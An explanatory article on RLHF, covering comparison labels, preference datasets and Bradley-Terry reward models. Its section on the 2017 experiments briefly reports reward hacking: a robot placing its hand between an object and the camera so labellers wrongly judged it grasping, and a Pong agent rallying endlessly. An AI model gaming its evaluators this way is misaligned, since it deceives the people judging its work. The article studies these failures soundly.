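# How language models learn unstated user preferences from comparison labels

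## Why developers ask people to compare answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training a language model on people's choices between answers. A person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these choices, fit a scoring function to them, and then train the model to write answers that score highly. OpenAI used the method to build ChatGPT, and Anthropic and Google have used it for Claude and Gemini. The method helps because people are rather bad at explaining what makes an answer good, and it doesn't require anyone to do so.

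A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token, meaning a word or a piece of one, given the text so far. To produce a response, the computer picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats until the response is complete. Developers first train the model to predict a very large body of text, much of it from the web. This training alone produces a model that continues documents well but answers questions badly. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base receives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by training the same base model further, names Bush, gives the dates of his two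 terms and stops.

Part of that further training is reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to higher rewards. Its policy is the probability it assigns to each available action in each situation. Lambert gives the example of a thermostat that has to keep a room at 70°F. At first it switches the heater on and off at random. Over many rounds, it receives more reward for heating the room when it is cold and leaving it alone when it is warm, and this becomes its policy. For a language model, the situation is the prompt x, the action is the entire response y, and the policy is the model. Each episode consists of one prompt, one response and one reward. The goal of training is to find the policy whose responses have the highest average reward, where r(x, y) is the reward for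 response y to prompt x.

### Writing the goal down

For a thermostat, the reward function r fits on one line. A harder case is a user who tells a chatbot that they have a presentation tomorrow and are panicking. Lambert gives two possible replies. The blunt one tells the user that they'll be fine and should practise the slides, sleep and stop overthinking it. The warm one acknowledges that this is stressful and normal, then suggests doing a single run-through, picking the one or two points the audience should remember, and then resting.

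Most people would probably prefer the warm reply, but a reward for mentioning practice and rest gives both replies full marks. If developers add a point for words of sympathy, training will push the model to open with sympathy everywhere, even when a user asks for a train timetable. They could withhold the point wherever sympathy is out of place, but then they would have to define "out of place", which was the hard part to begin with.

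Training a model to maximise a formula can raise its score while making its writing worse. ROUGE, a standard measure, scores a summary by how much its wording overlaps with a summary a person wrote. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) used ROUGE directly as the reward for a model that summarised news articles. The score rose from 38.3 to 41.2 on one version of the measure. But human evaluators, who rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 10, gave the new ones 4.18 for readability, compared with 6.76 for the same model without the ROUGE reward. One summary of a Formula 1 report trailed off into "To lead 2,000 laps. . In. . . And." Combining the ROUGE reward with ordinary next-word training raised readability to 7.04, so a crude rule can still be useful when other training keeps the prose readable.

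A rule no longer has to be a formula, since current models follow instructions in plain English, but the person writing the instruction may leave out something they care about. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, imagine a traveller who asks an AI agent for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with a very long layover, which the traveller didn't want but hadn't thought to rule out. Avoiding long layovers is an implicit preference, meaning one that shows in what people choose even though nobody has stated it.

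Their experiment compared instructions with choices. Each of 267 people chose between the lotteries in 13 pairs, wrote a prompt telling an AI how to choose for them, and later chose in 13 new pairs. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly predicted 74% of the new choices from the old choices and 71% from the prompt. With only two of the old choices, its predictions were as accurate as with the prompt.

The gap between the participants' prompts and their choice data was only three percentage points, and for a quarter of participants the prompt worked better. A lottery is also far simpler than a paragraph of advice. But in a follow-up, prompts written by an AI did about as well as the choice data. So the preferences could be put into words, although participants struggled to do this even with their own earlier choices on the screen.

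### Showing and choosing

People can often convey a goal better by demonstrating it than by stating it. In *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), people conveyed their rules for where objects should go more accurately by placing objects than by specifying the rules directly, and their descriptions in ordinary language often left things out. For the chatbot, demonstration means hiring people to write good replies to panicking presenters and training the model to imitate those replies.

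Imitation also has problems. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that the usual imitation objective doesn't distinguish serious errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as choosing the wrong synonym. It also trains the model to copy every demonstration, including the careless ones. Demonstrators also have limited attention. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, describe someone teaching a robot arm to carry a knife across a kitchen. The teacher carefully avoids the hot stove but sometimes forgets to keep the blade away from people, so the demonstrations mislead the robot about how much keeping away from people matters. Merker and colleagues then ask the teacher to choose between two movements that differ only in the neglected respect, and tell the teacher what to look at. In their user study,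 both measures improved what the robot learned.

People cannot demonstrate some tasks. For example, they cannot show a one-legged robot how to move its joints, and they may not be able to write a tactful reply even if they would choose it from a pair.

People can judge what they can neither define nor do, because defining, judging and doing require different abilities. To define a good reply, a person has to foresee every consideration that might come up and decide how to weigh them against each other before seeing any cases. To choose between two replies, they only have to react to the two in front of them, and need not know which consideration decided the choice. Performing a task adds the difficulty researchers call credit assignment, which is working out which of many small actions brought about the result. Anyone watching a gymnast can see whether she landed on her feet without knowing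 what her ankles did. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) propose that the machine learn what to achieve from a person's judgements and how to achieve it through reinforcement learning.

Asking people to compare answers relies on the assumption that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Leike and colleagues state this assumption openly and give a case where it fails. If the answer is just yes or no, checking it takes as much knowledge as giving it. They argue that asking for an explanation along with the answer makes judging easier again, because following an explanation is usually easier than coming up with one.

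Some developers also ask people to rate each attempt, for example out of ten, but one person's seven is another's five, and the same person's seven may drift over an afternoon. Choosing between two attempts needs no shared scale, but it shows only which one the person prefers. As Lambert notes, the preferred answer may still be wrong, so long as the other one was worse.

### The 2017 experiments

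A joint team at OpenAI and DeepMind made this practical. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari video games without giving them the score. They blacked out the part of the Atari screen that displays the points, and they kept episodes running when a robot fell over, because ending them early would have hinted at what counts as failure.

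Three processes ran side by side:

- The policy acted in the game or simulation, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to earn more predicted reward.
- Software picked pairs of clips from this behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and showed them to a person, who chose the better clip, called a tie, or clicked "can't tell".
- A neural network, the reward predictor, learned to score behaviour so that the clip with the higher total was the one the person would probably choose (the Bradley-Terry model supplies the exact formula).

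The policy's new behaviour was shown to a person, the person's choices trained the predictor, and the predictor's scores trained the policy. All three processes ran at the same time. To choose which pairs to show, the team trained several predictors and picked the pairs on which their predictions differed most. This was meant to use people's time on the most informative comparisons, but on some tasks it did worse than picking pairs at random.

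The comparisons took little human effort. Contractors spent three to five seconds on an average comparison, so each task needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their work. The robot tasks used 700 comparisons each and the Atari games 5,500. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did. In Atari, 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips covered 275,000 of the 50 million steps in a training run. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with $25 for the computing.

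With those 700 comparisons, the agents performed nearly as well on all eight robot tasks as agents trained on the true reward. Results on the seven Atari games were more mixed. Agents learned a good deal on most of them, but with human feedback they never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing to watch. On the driving game Enduro, agents trained with human feedback scored higher than agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent acting at random rarely overtakes a car, so the game's score gives it little to learn from, whereas the contractors rewarded any progress toward overtaking.

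The contractors in these experiments followed written instructions rather than their own taste. For the one-legged Hopper robot, they were told to prefer whichever clip moved the robot's centre further to the right, and to break near-ties by height. The Atari contractors had to play each game for five minutes beforehand. The benchmark results therefore establish that comparisons can convey a goal, cheaply and without a programmed reward, when the people choosing already have that goal spelled out for them. They leave open whether comparisons can convey something nobody has spelled out.

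Researchers wanted Hopper, a simulated robot, to do repeated backflips and land upright, but the simulator had no reward for this. Hopper learned to do it after 900 comparisons, in under an hour. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) puts this feedback at about 900 bits, less than one text message can hold, while the robot practised for the equivalent of 70 hours. Similarly, 800 comparisons taught a two-legged robot to run on one leg, and roughly 1,300 taught an agent playing the racing game Enduro to keep level with other cars instead of passing them.

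OpenAI's team wrote a reward for the backflip by hand in two hours, although people often retell the task as one for which nobody could write a reward. The formula, given in a footnote to OpenAI's post, multiplies backward roll by a factor that grows with height, among other things. It produces a backflip, but one the team considered much less elegant than the result of an hour of comparisons. The team apparently could not express that elegance in the formula. The researchers had also made the comparisons themselves, and they knew what they wanted.

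Two failures from the same work also occur, in other forms, with language models. In the first, when the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points without trying to score, and batted the ball back and forth forever. *Learning through human feedback* (Leike, Martic and Legg, 2017) explains that once feedback stops, the agent keeps reaching situations that no person has judged, and the predictor can badly overrate them. In the second, labellers mistakenly approved of a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but only appeared to, because it had put its hand between the object and the camera. Adding thick white lines to the scene fixed the problem in that case by making depth easier to judge.

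### From clips to answers

For language models the clips become written responses, and the person comparing them is a labeller, who may be a hired rater or an ordinary user. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the version that most later work builds on, starting from a model that has already learned to predict text:

1. Labellers write good responses to about 13,000 prompts, and the model learns to imitate them.
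2. The model produces several responses to each of some 33,000 prompts, and labellers mark which they prefer.
3. A second network, the reward model, learns from these comparison labels to give any response a single score.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its responses to a further 31,000 prompts score highly.

Developers have since added a lot to these stages, in particular reinforcement learning on math and programming problems, where software can check the answer. They still use comparison labels for qualities that software cannot check, such as whether a reply to a frightened person is kind.

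Suppose a labeller reads the two replies to the panicking presenter and picks the warm one. That reply is more sympathetic, but it is also twice as long, at 48 words against 24, and includes a piece of advice that the blunt one lacks. The comparison label contains the prompt, the two replies and the labeller's choice, but not the reason for it. Training on many labels like this could therefore make a model kinder, or only more long-winded.

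## What goes into a preference dataset

Before a labeller can pick the warm reply over the blunt one, somebody has to choose the prompt and produce the two replies. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, break the making of a dataset into these three steps. If x is the prompt and y₁ and y₂ are the responses, the probability of a given record is

Pr(x) × Pr(y₁, y₂ | x) × Pr(label | x, y₁, y₂)

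where the bar means "given". This holds for any dataset, since it is just the chain rule of probability. It is useful because the developer makes a different decision at each step: where to get prompts, which models should write the responses and how varied those should be, and whom to hire as labellers and what to tell them.

### Where the prompts come from

Ouyang and colleagues took about 26,600 of their 33,000 reward-model prompts from customers who were trying out earlier versions of the model, and labellers wrote the rest. The labellers' prompts were needed to get started, because people seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions. The researchers removed near-duplicates and took at most 200 prompts from any one user. Nearly half of the customers' prompts asked the model to write something. More than 96% of the data was in English, so the labels carry little information about what makes a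 good answer in Hindi.

The labellers for Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset wrote all the prompts themselves, in live conversation with a model (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). At each turn the labeller saw two responses and chose one to continue from. In about 118,000 comparisons the labeller wanted help with something and chose the more helpful response. In another 44,000 the labeller was trying to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful one. Each choice influenced the next prompt, and the helpful conversations tended to improve as they went on while the hostile ones got worse. Bai and colleagues came to believe that this made it harder to train one model to be both helpful and harmless, and they advised others to have labellers mostly choose the better response.

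A labeller who wrote the prompt knows what it was meant to ask, whereas OpenAI's labellers had to guess what a stranger wanted and skipped prompts that were too unclear. But labellers who judge answers to their own prompts may favour the answer that agrees with them. Lambert's *Preference Data* lists as an open question whether the same person should write the prompt and judge the answers.

### Pairs that differ, and pairs that don't

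A choice between two responses can only reveal preferences about the ways they differ. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that appeals to their faith, and others would like a secular one about healing taking time. If the model only writes secular replies, both groups have to choose between two of those, and their labels won't show that they wanted different things.

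Suppose that a labeller's liking for a response y includes a term w × t(y), where t(y) is how religious the response is and w is how much the labeller likes that (negative if they dislike it). A comparison depends on the difference in liking between the two responses, to which this term contributes w × (t(y₁) − t(y₂)). If t(y₁) = t(y₂) in every pair, the contribution is zero whatever w is. People who love religious consolation and people who can't stand it will then give the same labels, other things being equal, and collecting more labels on such pairs won't distinguish them. Having religious replies to one prompt and secular replies to another doesn't help either, because labellers only compare responses to the same prompt.

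Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences from expressed ones. A preference is measurable if the paired responses differ in the relevant trait, so that the dataset could reveal it. It is expressed if the trait predicts which response labellers chose. Measurable preferences depend only on the prompts and responses, so a developer can check for them before paying for labels.

A preference can be measurable even if labellers hardly express it. In Zhang and colleagues' own dataset, Community Alignment, the two responses in 12% of pairs differed in whether they made the answer depend on the user's circumstances. But Movva and colleagues, who used software to extract such traits from the data, found that this trait changed a response's chance of winning by only one percentage point. A preference that labellers do express need not be their reason for choosing a response. In the presenter's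 pair, for example, kindness and length both predict the choice.

How a developer generates responses strongly affects what can be measured. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models in late 2023. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues collected 233,319 comparisons in 2025 from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Both teams used the same sentence to invite people to talk about "something important to you or that represents your values", although PRISM also included conversations on controversial subjects and on anything people liked.

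PRISM's software sent each opening prompt to several of the 21 models independently and showed up to four responses. After that it drew two responses at a time from whichever model the person had rated highest, and these were more alike. Community Alignment used a single model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and asked it for several responses at once "that represent diverse values". (In the opening turn, one of the four responses was the model's ordinary answer.)

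Movva and colleagues found that responses vary in different ways in PRISM, which uses 21 models, and Community Alignment, which uses one. PRISM's paired responses differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages at all. When asked about abortion, for example, one model gives information and another declines. Community Alignment's responses are fairly uniform in style but differ in content, such as whether they suggest practical steps or a change of mindset. PRISM would probably be more useful to a developer who wants to know how people like a model to handle a touchy subject, and Community Alignment to one who wants to know what advice people like.

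PRISM also used older models than the other dataset, and Kirk and colleagues instructed them to stay within 50 words, which leaves little room for differences in content. To isolate the effect of the responses, Zhang and colleagues paired PRISM's prompts with three sets of responses: the originals from 21 models, independent draws from Llama 3.3 70B, and responses from the same model when asked for diverse values. GPT-4o then labelled the pairs according to a known taste, always choosing, for example, the response closer to traditional values. If the pairs could convey this taste, a model trained on them should acquire it.

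Reinforcement learning hardly changed a small Llama model when the responses in the preference data were independent draws from one model. GPT-4o judged the trained model's answers more traditional than the original model's 51% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The figure was 58% with the 21 models' responses and 83% with the deliberately diverse ones. Zhang and colleagues tried four values, four ways of adapting the model and two model sizes, and the diverse responses gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations. GPT-4o sometimes misjudged which response fitted a value better, but it judged all three sets.

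The models could write traditional answers but rarely did so by default. When they answered everyday prompts four times independently, at least one of the four answers was traditional only 15% of the time, averaged across models. Asking for diverse values raised this to 60%. Yet when Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in the five countries, preferences of this kind varied widely within every country.

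Besides variety, developers care about which model writes the responses. Lambert describes a common assumption that they should come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because models write differently and the labels should concern text that the model is likely to produce. For the last part of HH-RLHF, Bai and colleagues gave labellers newly trained models roughly once a week for about five weeks.

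### What labellers are told

Labellers usually don't have to explain their choices, but developers often give them criteria beforehand. OpenAI wrote detailed instructions for its roughly 40 labellers, trained them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The excerpt that Ouyang and colleagues published defines "helpful", "truthful" and "harmless" with examples. A helpful response isn't rambling, and doesn't assume that "football" means the American game. For most tasks, "being harmless and truthful is more important than being helpful", but labellers can still choose a much more helpful response if it is only slightly less truthful or harmless and the stakes are low. In borderline cases, they should rely on their own preference by asking themselves "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant".

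That excerpt comes from the instructions for the final evaluation. OpenAI gave labellers a different order of priorities when they compared responses for the training data, with helpfulness first.

Anthropic left more to its labellers. Bai and colleagues mostly let them interpret helpfulness and harmlessness "as they see fit". They expected human feedback to be most valuable where people's intuitions are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". But Anthropic did give the labellers some guidance, including a page of worked examples. In one example, a model quotes $317 for a flight from Dallas to Atlanta, which Anthropic called a terrible response because the model couldn't know the price. Anthropic also explained on that page that when someone describes a difficult personal situation, "helping might involve showing empathy and understanding", whereas a practical request calls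 for a concise answer.

This is similar to the rule about when sympathy is out of place, which was hard to put into a reward function. A labeller who has read the page and picks the warm reply to the panicking presenter may therefore be partly following Anthropic's stated preference, and the label alone doesn't show how much of the choice was the labeller's own.

Community Alignment instructed its annotators, "Do not consider what you think the company or others might value." Kirk and colleagues likewise gave PRISM's participants no guidelines on what makes a response good. The 2017 contractors, by contrast, were told to prefer whichever robot had moved further to the right. Commercial practice now seems closer to OpenAI's approach. Lambert describes developers and data vendors agreeing on "intricate documents with extensive details, corner cases, and priorities". Labels made under such a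 document mostly show how to apply and weigh its criteria, but that still adds a good deal that the document doesn't contain.

Labellers don't always follow their instructions. Anthropic warned its labellers that the model invented web addresses and told them never to reward a falsehood, but they often preferred responses with dead links.

### How often labellers agree

Two people tossing coins would agree half the time. Labellers do better than this, though not enormously:

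- Ouyang and colleagues' training labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. A second group, whom OpenAI hired without a screening test, agreed on 77.3%.
- OpenAI's researchers, comparing summaries for Stiennon and colleagues, agreed with one another 73% of the time.
- Bai and colleagues agreed with their own labellers only about 63% of the time, on some 320 comparisons that they suspected were an unrepresentative sample.
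- In *TaP* (2025), human labellers came close to 80% agreement on 300 pairs, each with responses from two different models.

OpenAI's longer instructions may not explain the gap between its figures and Anthropic's, because the 63% measures agreement between researchers and labellers rather than among labellers, and the conversations were different. Agreement also depends on the pairs being compared. Bai and colleagues found that labellers who discussed difficult topics often got lower agreement scores, because the choices were harder. The researchers selected labellers by spot-checking their writing, which was simpler than checking their labels, guessing that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations would also judge well.

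If each pair has one right answer and every labeller independently finds it with the same probability q, two labellers will both be right or both be wrong, and so agree, with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 73% then corresponds to q of about 84%, and 63% to about 76%. Developers can reduce such errors by collecting several labels for each pair. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had at least three experts judge each pair of research reports and took the majority's choice. Under the same assumptions, a majority of three labellers who are each right 84% of the time would be right 93% of the time.

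The assumption of one right answer is doubtful for many prompts, since people want different things and a majority vote discards what the minority wanted. But differences in taste can't explain all disagreement, because people also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how models should use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of 75 cases. The sample is small and the task unusual, but this rate is no higher than the agreement between different people at OpenAI.

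### How much one label conveys

A label with two possible values carries at most one bit, which is the information in a fair coin toss. OpenAI's figure of 900 bits for the backflip is therefore an upper limit. If a developer can already predict the label with probability p, learning it conveys on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This is 1 when p is 50% and 0.47 when p is 90%. Labellers' mistakes reduce it further. If they are right with probability q, a label conveys at most 1 − H(q) bits about the right answer, or a little over a third of a bit when q is 84%.

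The best pair is one where the labeller has a clear preference and the developer doesn't know which response they prefer. A label can also be unpredictable because the two responses are nearly identical, but then the labeller's choice is effectively random and shows nothing about what they value.

Developers can get more than one bit from each prompt by asking for more than one choice. Ouyang and colleagues had labellers rank four to nine responses per prompt, which gives 6 to 36 pairs. These pairs overlap, because someone who prefers A to B and B to C will nearly always prefer A to C. A complete ranking of nine responses without ties therefore holds at most log₂(9!), or about 18.5 bits, rather than 36. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted, fitting the training examples too closely to judge new ones well. They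 solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together. Anthropic's labellers marked how strongly they preferred a response, but Bai and colleagues discarded some of this information by dropping the weakest preferences and giving all the others equal weight.

Another approach is to be choosy about which pairs to label. A model can write a dozen responses for much less than it costs to have a person compare two, so Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, propose generating many responses and labelling only the most informative pairs. They analyse a method that trains the policy on the labels directly, and prove that with n labels the policy falls short of the best possible one by an amount that scales with

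tr(I Σ⁺) / n

Here Σ describes how the chosen pairs differ, Σ⁺ is its generalised inverse, and the matrix I describes how much each kind of difference matters to the policy's behaviour. The trace, tr, sums a matrix's diagonal entries.

In a simple case, responses vary in two equally important traits and each pair differs in only one of them. If a fraction s of the pairs differ in the first trait, the expression becomes (1/s + 1/(1 − s)) / n. An even split gives 4/n. With s at 99%, the result is about 101/n, so the developer needs about 25 times as many labels for an equally good policy. If no pairs differ in the second trait, no number of labels is enough, as with the religious replies.

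Han and colleagues used their rule to choose half of the 160,800 pairs in HH-RLHF's training data, and trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters on them. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this model had a higher win rate than one trained on an arbitrary half. The result shows that some existing pairs are more useful for training than others, but it doesn't test the proposal to generate extra responses. They tested that proposal on film reviews with an old model, GPT-2-large, using eight responses to each of 175 prompts. The chosen pairs again did better than arbitrary ones. These experiments don't establish that the gain carries over to models of the size that companies deploy. In 2017, a different rule for picking informative pairs sometimes did worse than random selection.

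Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each question, because a model learns little about finer distinctions from a pair with an obvious winner. But people's choices are less stable when the responses are close. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people who had at first found one response only slightly better preferred it again three days later in just 17 of 29 cases.

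## How a reward model turns comparisons into scores

Each comparison label compares two responses, but the reward model has to score each response on its own. Developers train it until the responses labellers chose tend to score higher than the ones they rejected.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Fitting scores to choices requires an assumption about how the two are related. Most developers use one that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a hidden strength p, and the chance that a judge prefers item 1 to item 2 is p₁ / (p₁ + p₂). For example, if item 1 is three times as strong as item 2, the chance that the judge prefers it is three in four.

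Strengths have to be positive, whereas a network can output any number, so developers set p = e^r and let the network output r. As Lambert shows, a line of algebra then gives

Pr(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has a 73% chance, 2 points higher an 88% chance, and 3 points higher a 95% chance. The gap in scores equals the log-odds of the choice, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of choosing y₁ to the probability of choosing y₂. If 73% of labellers pick the warm reply to the panicking presenter and 27% pick the blunt one, the odds are 2.7 to 1 and the gap is ln 2.7, or about 1.

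For each label, training tries to reduce the loss

−log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

The loss is −log σ(gap), where the gap is the chosen response's score minus the other response's score. It is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.31 when the chosen response is ahead by 1, and 1.31 when it is behind by 1. Each label raises the chosen response's score and lowers the other's in proportion to 1 − σ(gap), the probability the model gave to the labeller choosing the other response. Labels that the model already predicts with confidence therefore hardly change it, while surprising labels change it a lot, including those that are mistakes on easy pairs.

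The logarithm in the loss makes the scores reflect how divided labellers were. Suppose 73% of them choose A over B, and let g be A's score minus B's. The average loss is −0.73 log σ(g) − 0.27 log σ(−g). Its slope is σ(g) − 0.73, so the loss is lowest when σ(g), the model's predicted probability that a labeller chooses A, is 73%. If developers instead maximised the average probability that the model gives to the labels, without the logarithm, the best gap would be infinite, because widening it raises the probability of 73% of the labels and lowers that of the other 27% by the same amount.

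### What a score means

The formula uses only differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding a constant such as 5 to the score of every response to one prompt therefore changes no prediction, and the constant can be different for each prompt. For this reason, *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 work on the theory of deep learning, warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of value. If a reply to the presenter scores 3 and a train timetable written for another prompt scores 1, the reply isn't necessarily the better answer. No score marks a response as good enough either, because labellers only choose the better of two.

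The scale of the scores is meaningful, because doubling every score would change a predicted 73% chance that a labeller picks A over B to 88%. The gap between two scores measures how consistently people choose one response over the other, and strength of preference affects it only by changing how often they do so. If everyone finds A very slightly better than B and therefore picks it, the best-fitting gap is infinite. If half the labellers love A and hate B, and the other half feel the reverse, the gap is zero.

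This would be harmless if people always chose less consistently when they cared less. That is plausible for one person comparing responses of similar quality, but less so for a group of people with different tastes. Developers can also ask labellers how strongly they prefer a response and fit the scores to these graded answers, as *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) does using ordinal regression. But graded labels can be wrong in more ways, because a labeller can overstate a preference as well as reverse it.

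Most pairs get only one label, which usually can't show how often labellers would prefer one reply to the other. If the model could set each pair's gap separately, it would keep widening every gap in the direction of its single label. But it uses the same parameters for all pairs, so it effectively pools pairs it represents similarly. If labellers chose the warmer reply in 73% of thousands of similar pairs, the gap for such pairs settles near 1. Lambert says developers usually train on the data only once to avoid overfitting.

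### When no scores fit

Suppose that labellers choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Each gap in score is about 1, so A scores about 2 higher than C, and the model predicts that labellers will choose A over C 88% of the time. They might choose it less often if A is a little longer than B and B a little longer than C, because labellers may overlook small differences in length but lose patience when one response is much longer than the other. If they choose A over C only 60% of the time, the log-odds for that pair are 0.4 instead of 2, and no three scores can produce all three percentages.

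Training still produces scores. If the three pairs are equally common in the data, the loss is lowest when neighboring scores are about 0.46 apart, and the model predicts 61%, 61% and 72%. All three predictions are off by more than ten points, but the model matches each response's overall win rate. For example, A wins 66.5% of its comparisons both in the data and in the model's predictions.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what happens in general. They start from the data without assuming that any true scores exist. For any two responses y and y′ to the same prompt, let P(y, y′) be the share of records in which y beat y′. Then the data contain the following information about people's preference between them:

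ω(y over y′) = P(y, y′) / (P(y, y′) + P(y′, y))

This is simply how often y won when the two met. For pairs that never met, it is undefined.

Scores can reproduce these win rates exactly if and only if each response y can be given a positive strength h(y) such that the odds of y against y′ equal h(y) / h(y′) for every compared pair. The score is then log h(y). In the example, the odds of A against B and of B against C are both 2.7, so the odds of A against C would have to be 2.7 × 2.7, or 7.3. The observed odds are 1.5, so no set of scores can reproduce all three win rates exactly.

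Pukdee and colleagues also describe a way of making data that always meets this condition. For each prompt, a developer draws the winner from one distribution of responses, p₊, and the loser from another, p₋, independently of each other. The odds of y against y′ are then

p₊(y) p₋(y′) / (p₊(y′) p₋(y))

This has the required form, with h = p₊ / p₋. A response's score is the logarithm of how many times more common it is among winners than among losers. If a developer has a good model write all the winners and a bad model write all the losers, the pairs satisfy the independence condition by design. Editing a bad response into a good one breaks independence because the winner then depends on the loser, so the Bradley-Terry model may not suit such pairs. When labellers pick the winner, the scores may or may not fit their choices.

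If no scores fit exactly, training finds the closest ones. Pukdee and colleagues prove that, apart from constants, the loss is the average over compared pairs of

ω log(ω / q) + (1 − ω) log((1 − ω) / (1 − q))

where q is the model's prediction for the pair. This expression is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and it is zero only when q = ω. Each pair counts in proportion to how often it appears in the data, so developers influence the scores by choosing which pairs to show, even if nobody's preferences change. In the three-response example, the fit depends on how common the A–C comparison is:

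| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| What labellers chose | 73% | 73% | 60% |
| Model, all pairs equally common | 61% | 61% | 72% |
| Model, A–C a tenth as common as each other pair | 70% | 70% | 85% |
| Model, A–C ten times as common as each other pair | 56% | 56% | 62% |

More labels don't help with this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues generated two sets of artificial preferences among 16 items, one that scores could fit and one that they couldn't. Raising the number of comparisons from 128 to about 131,000 reduced the average error in the predicted probabilities from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points in the first set. In the second, the error was still 6.6 points, down from 10.2, even though the scores had come close to the best available ones.

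### How many labels it takes

Even when suitable scores exist, the model can only estimate them from a finite number of labels. In the analysis by Pukdee and colleagues, the quality of that estimate depends on two properties. One is the margin, the true gap between two responses' scores. The model ranks a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the gap is smaller than the gap itself, so it can rank pairs with wide margins correctly even when its estimates are rough.

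The other is connectivity, written λ, which describes how well the compared pairs cover the differences that will matter later. For any two scoring functions that the network could learn, we can divide how much they disagree about the training pairs by how much they disagree about the responses on which the model will be used. λ is the smallest value of this ratio for any two such functions. If λ is close to zero, two reward models could agree on nearly every training pair and still rank new responses quite differently. In the case of the grieving user, λ is zero if no pair of replies differs in how religious they are.

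For any threshold k, Pukdee and colleagues prove (with high probability, and assuming the network can represent the true scores) that accuracy is at least

(share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − D × complexity / (k² λ)

where D is a constant. The complexity term is larger for more flexible networks and typically shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. To keep the same guarantee with half the connectivity, a developer would therefore need about four times as many labels. This is a worst-case bound, and actual training can do much better.

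Their artificial experiments broadly agreed with the earlier findings. When they respaced the true scores evenly, without changing the order, the model learned the order from fewer comparisons. When they drew losing responses that were nearly always terrible or nearly always excellent, connectivity and accuracy both dropped. However, high connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy, and raising it didn't help when margins were too narrow.

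They also trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four real datasets and tested them all on general-purpose requests from UltraFeedback, one of the four. The model trained on UltraFeedback was right 82% of the time. HH-RLHF had almost as wide a margin as UltraFeedback but about a third of the connectivity, and the model trained on it reached 74%. SHP had the highest connectivity but the narrowest margins, and its model reached 78%. This is weak evidence, because there were only four datasets, they differ in many other ways, and the test labels came from another reward model rather than from people.

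### Scoring responses nobody has compared

A language model rarely writes the same long response twice, so nearly every response a reward model scores is new. If each response had its own separate score, as each player does in a chess ranking, the labels wouldn't help score new ones. A reward model can score new responses because it is itself a language model, with the last step changed to output a score.

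Developers usually start from a pretrained model that has also learned to follow instructions. As it reads the prompt and response, it computes a hidden state at each token, a list of several thousand numbers that represents the text so far. To write text, a final layer would convert the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Developers replace this layer with a much smaller one, which multiplies each number in the last token's hidden state by a weight and adds up the results:

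r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Here h is the hidden state and w is the list of weights. Training usually adjusts both w and the network that computes h.

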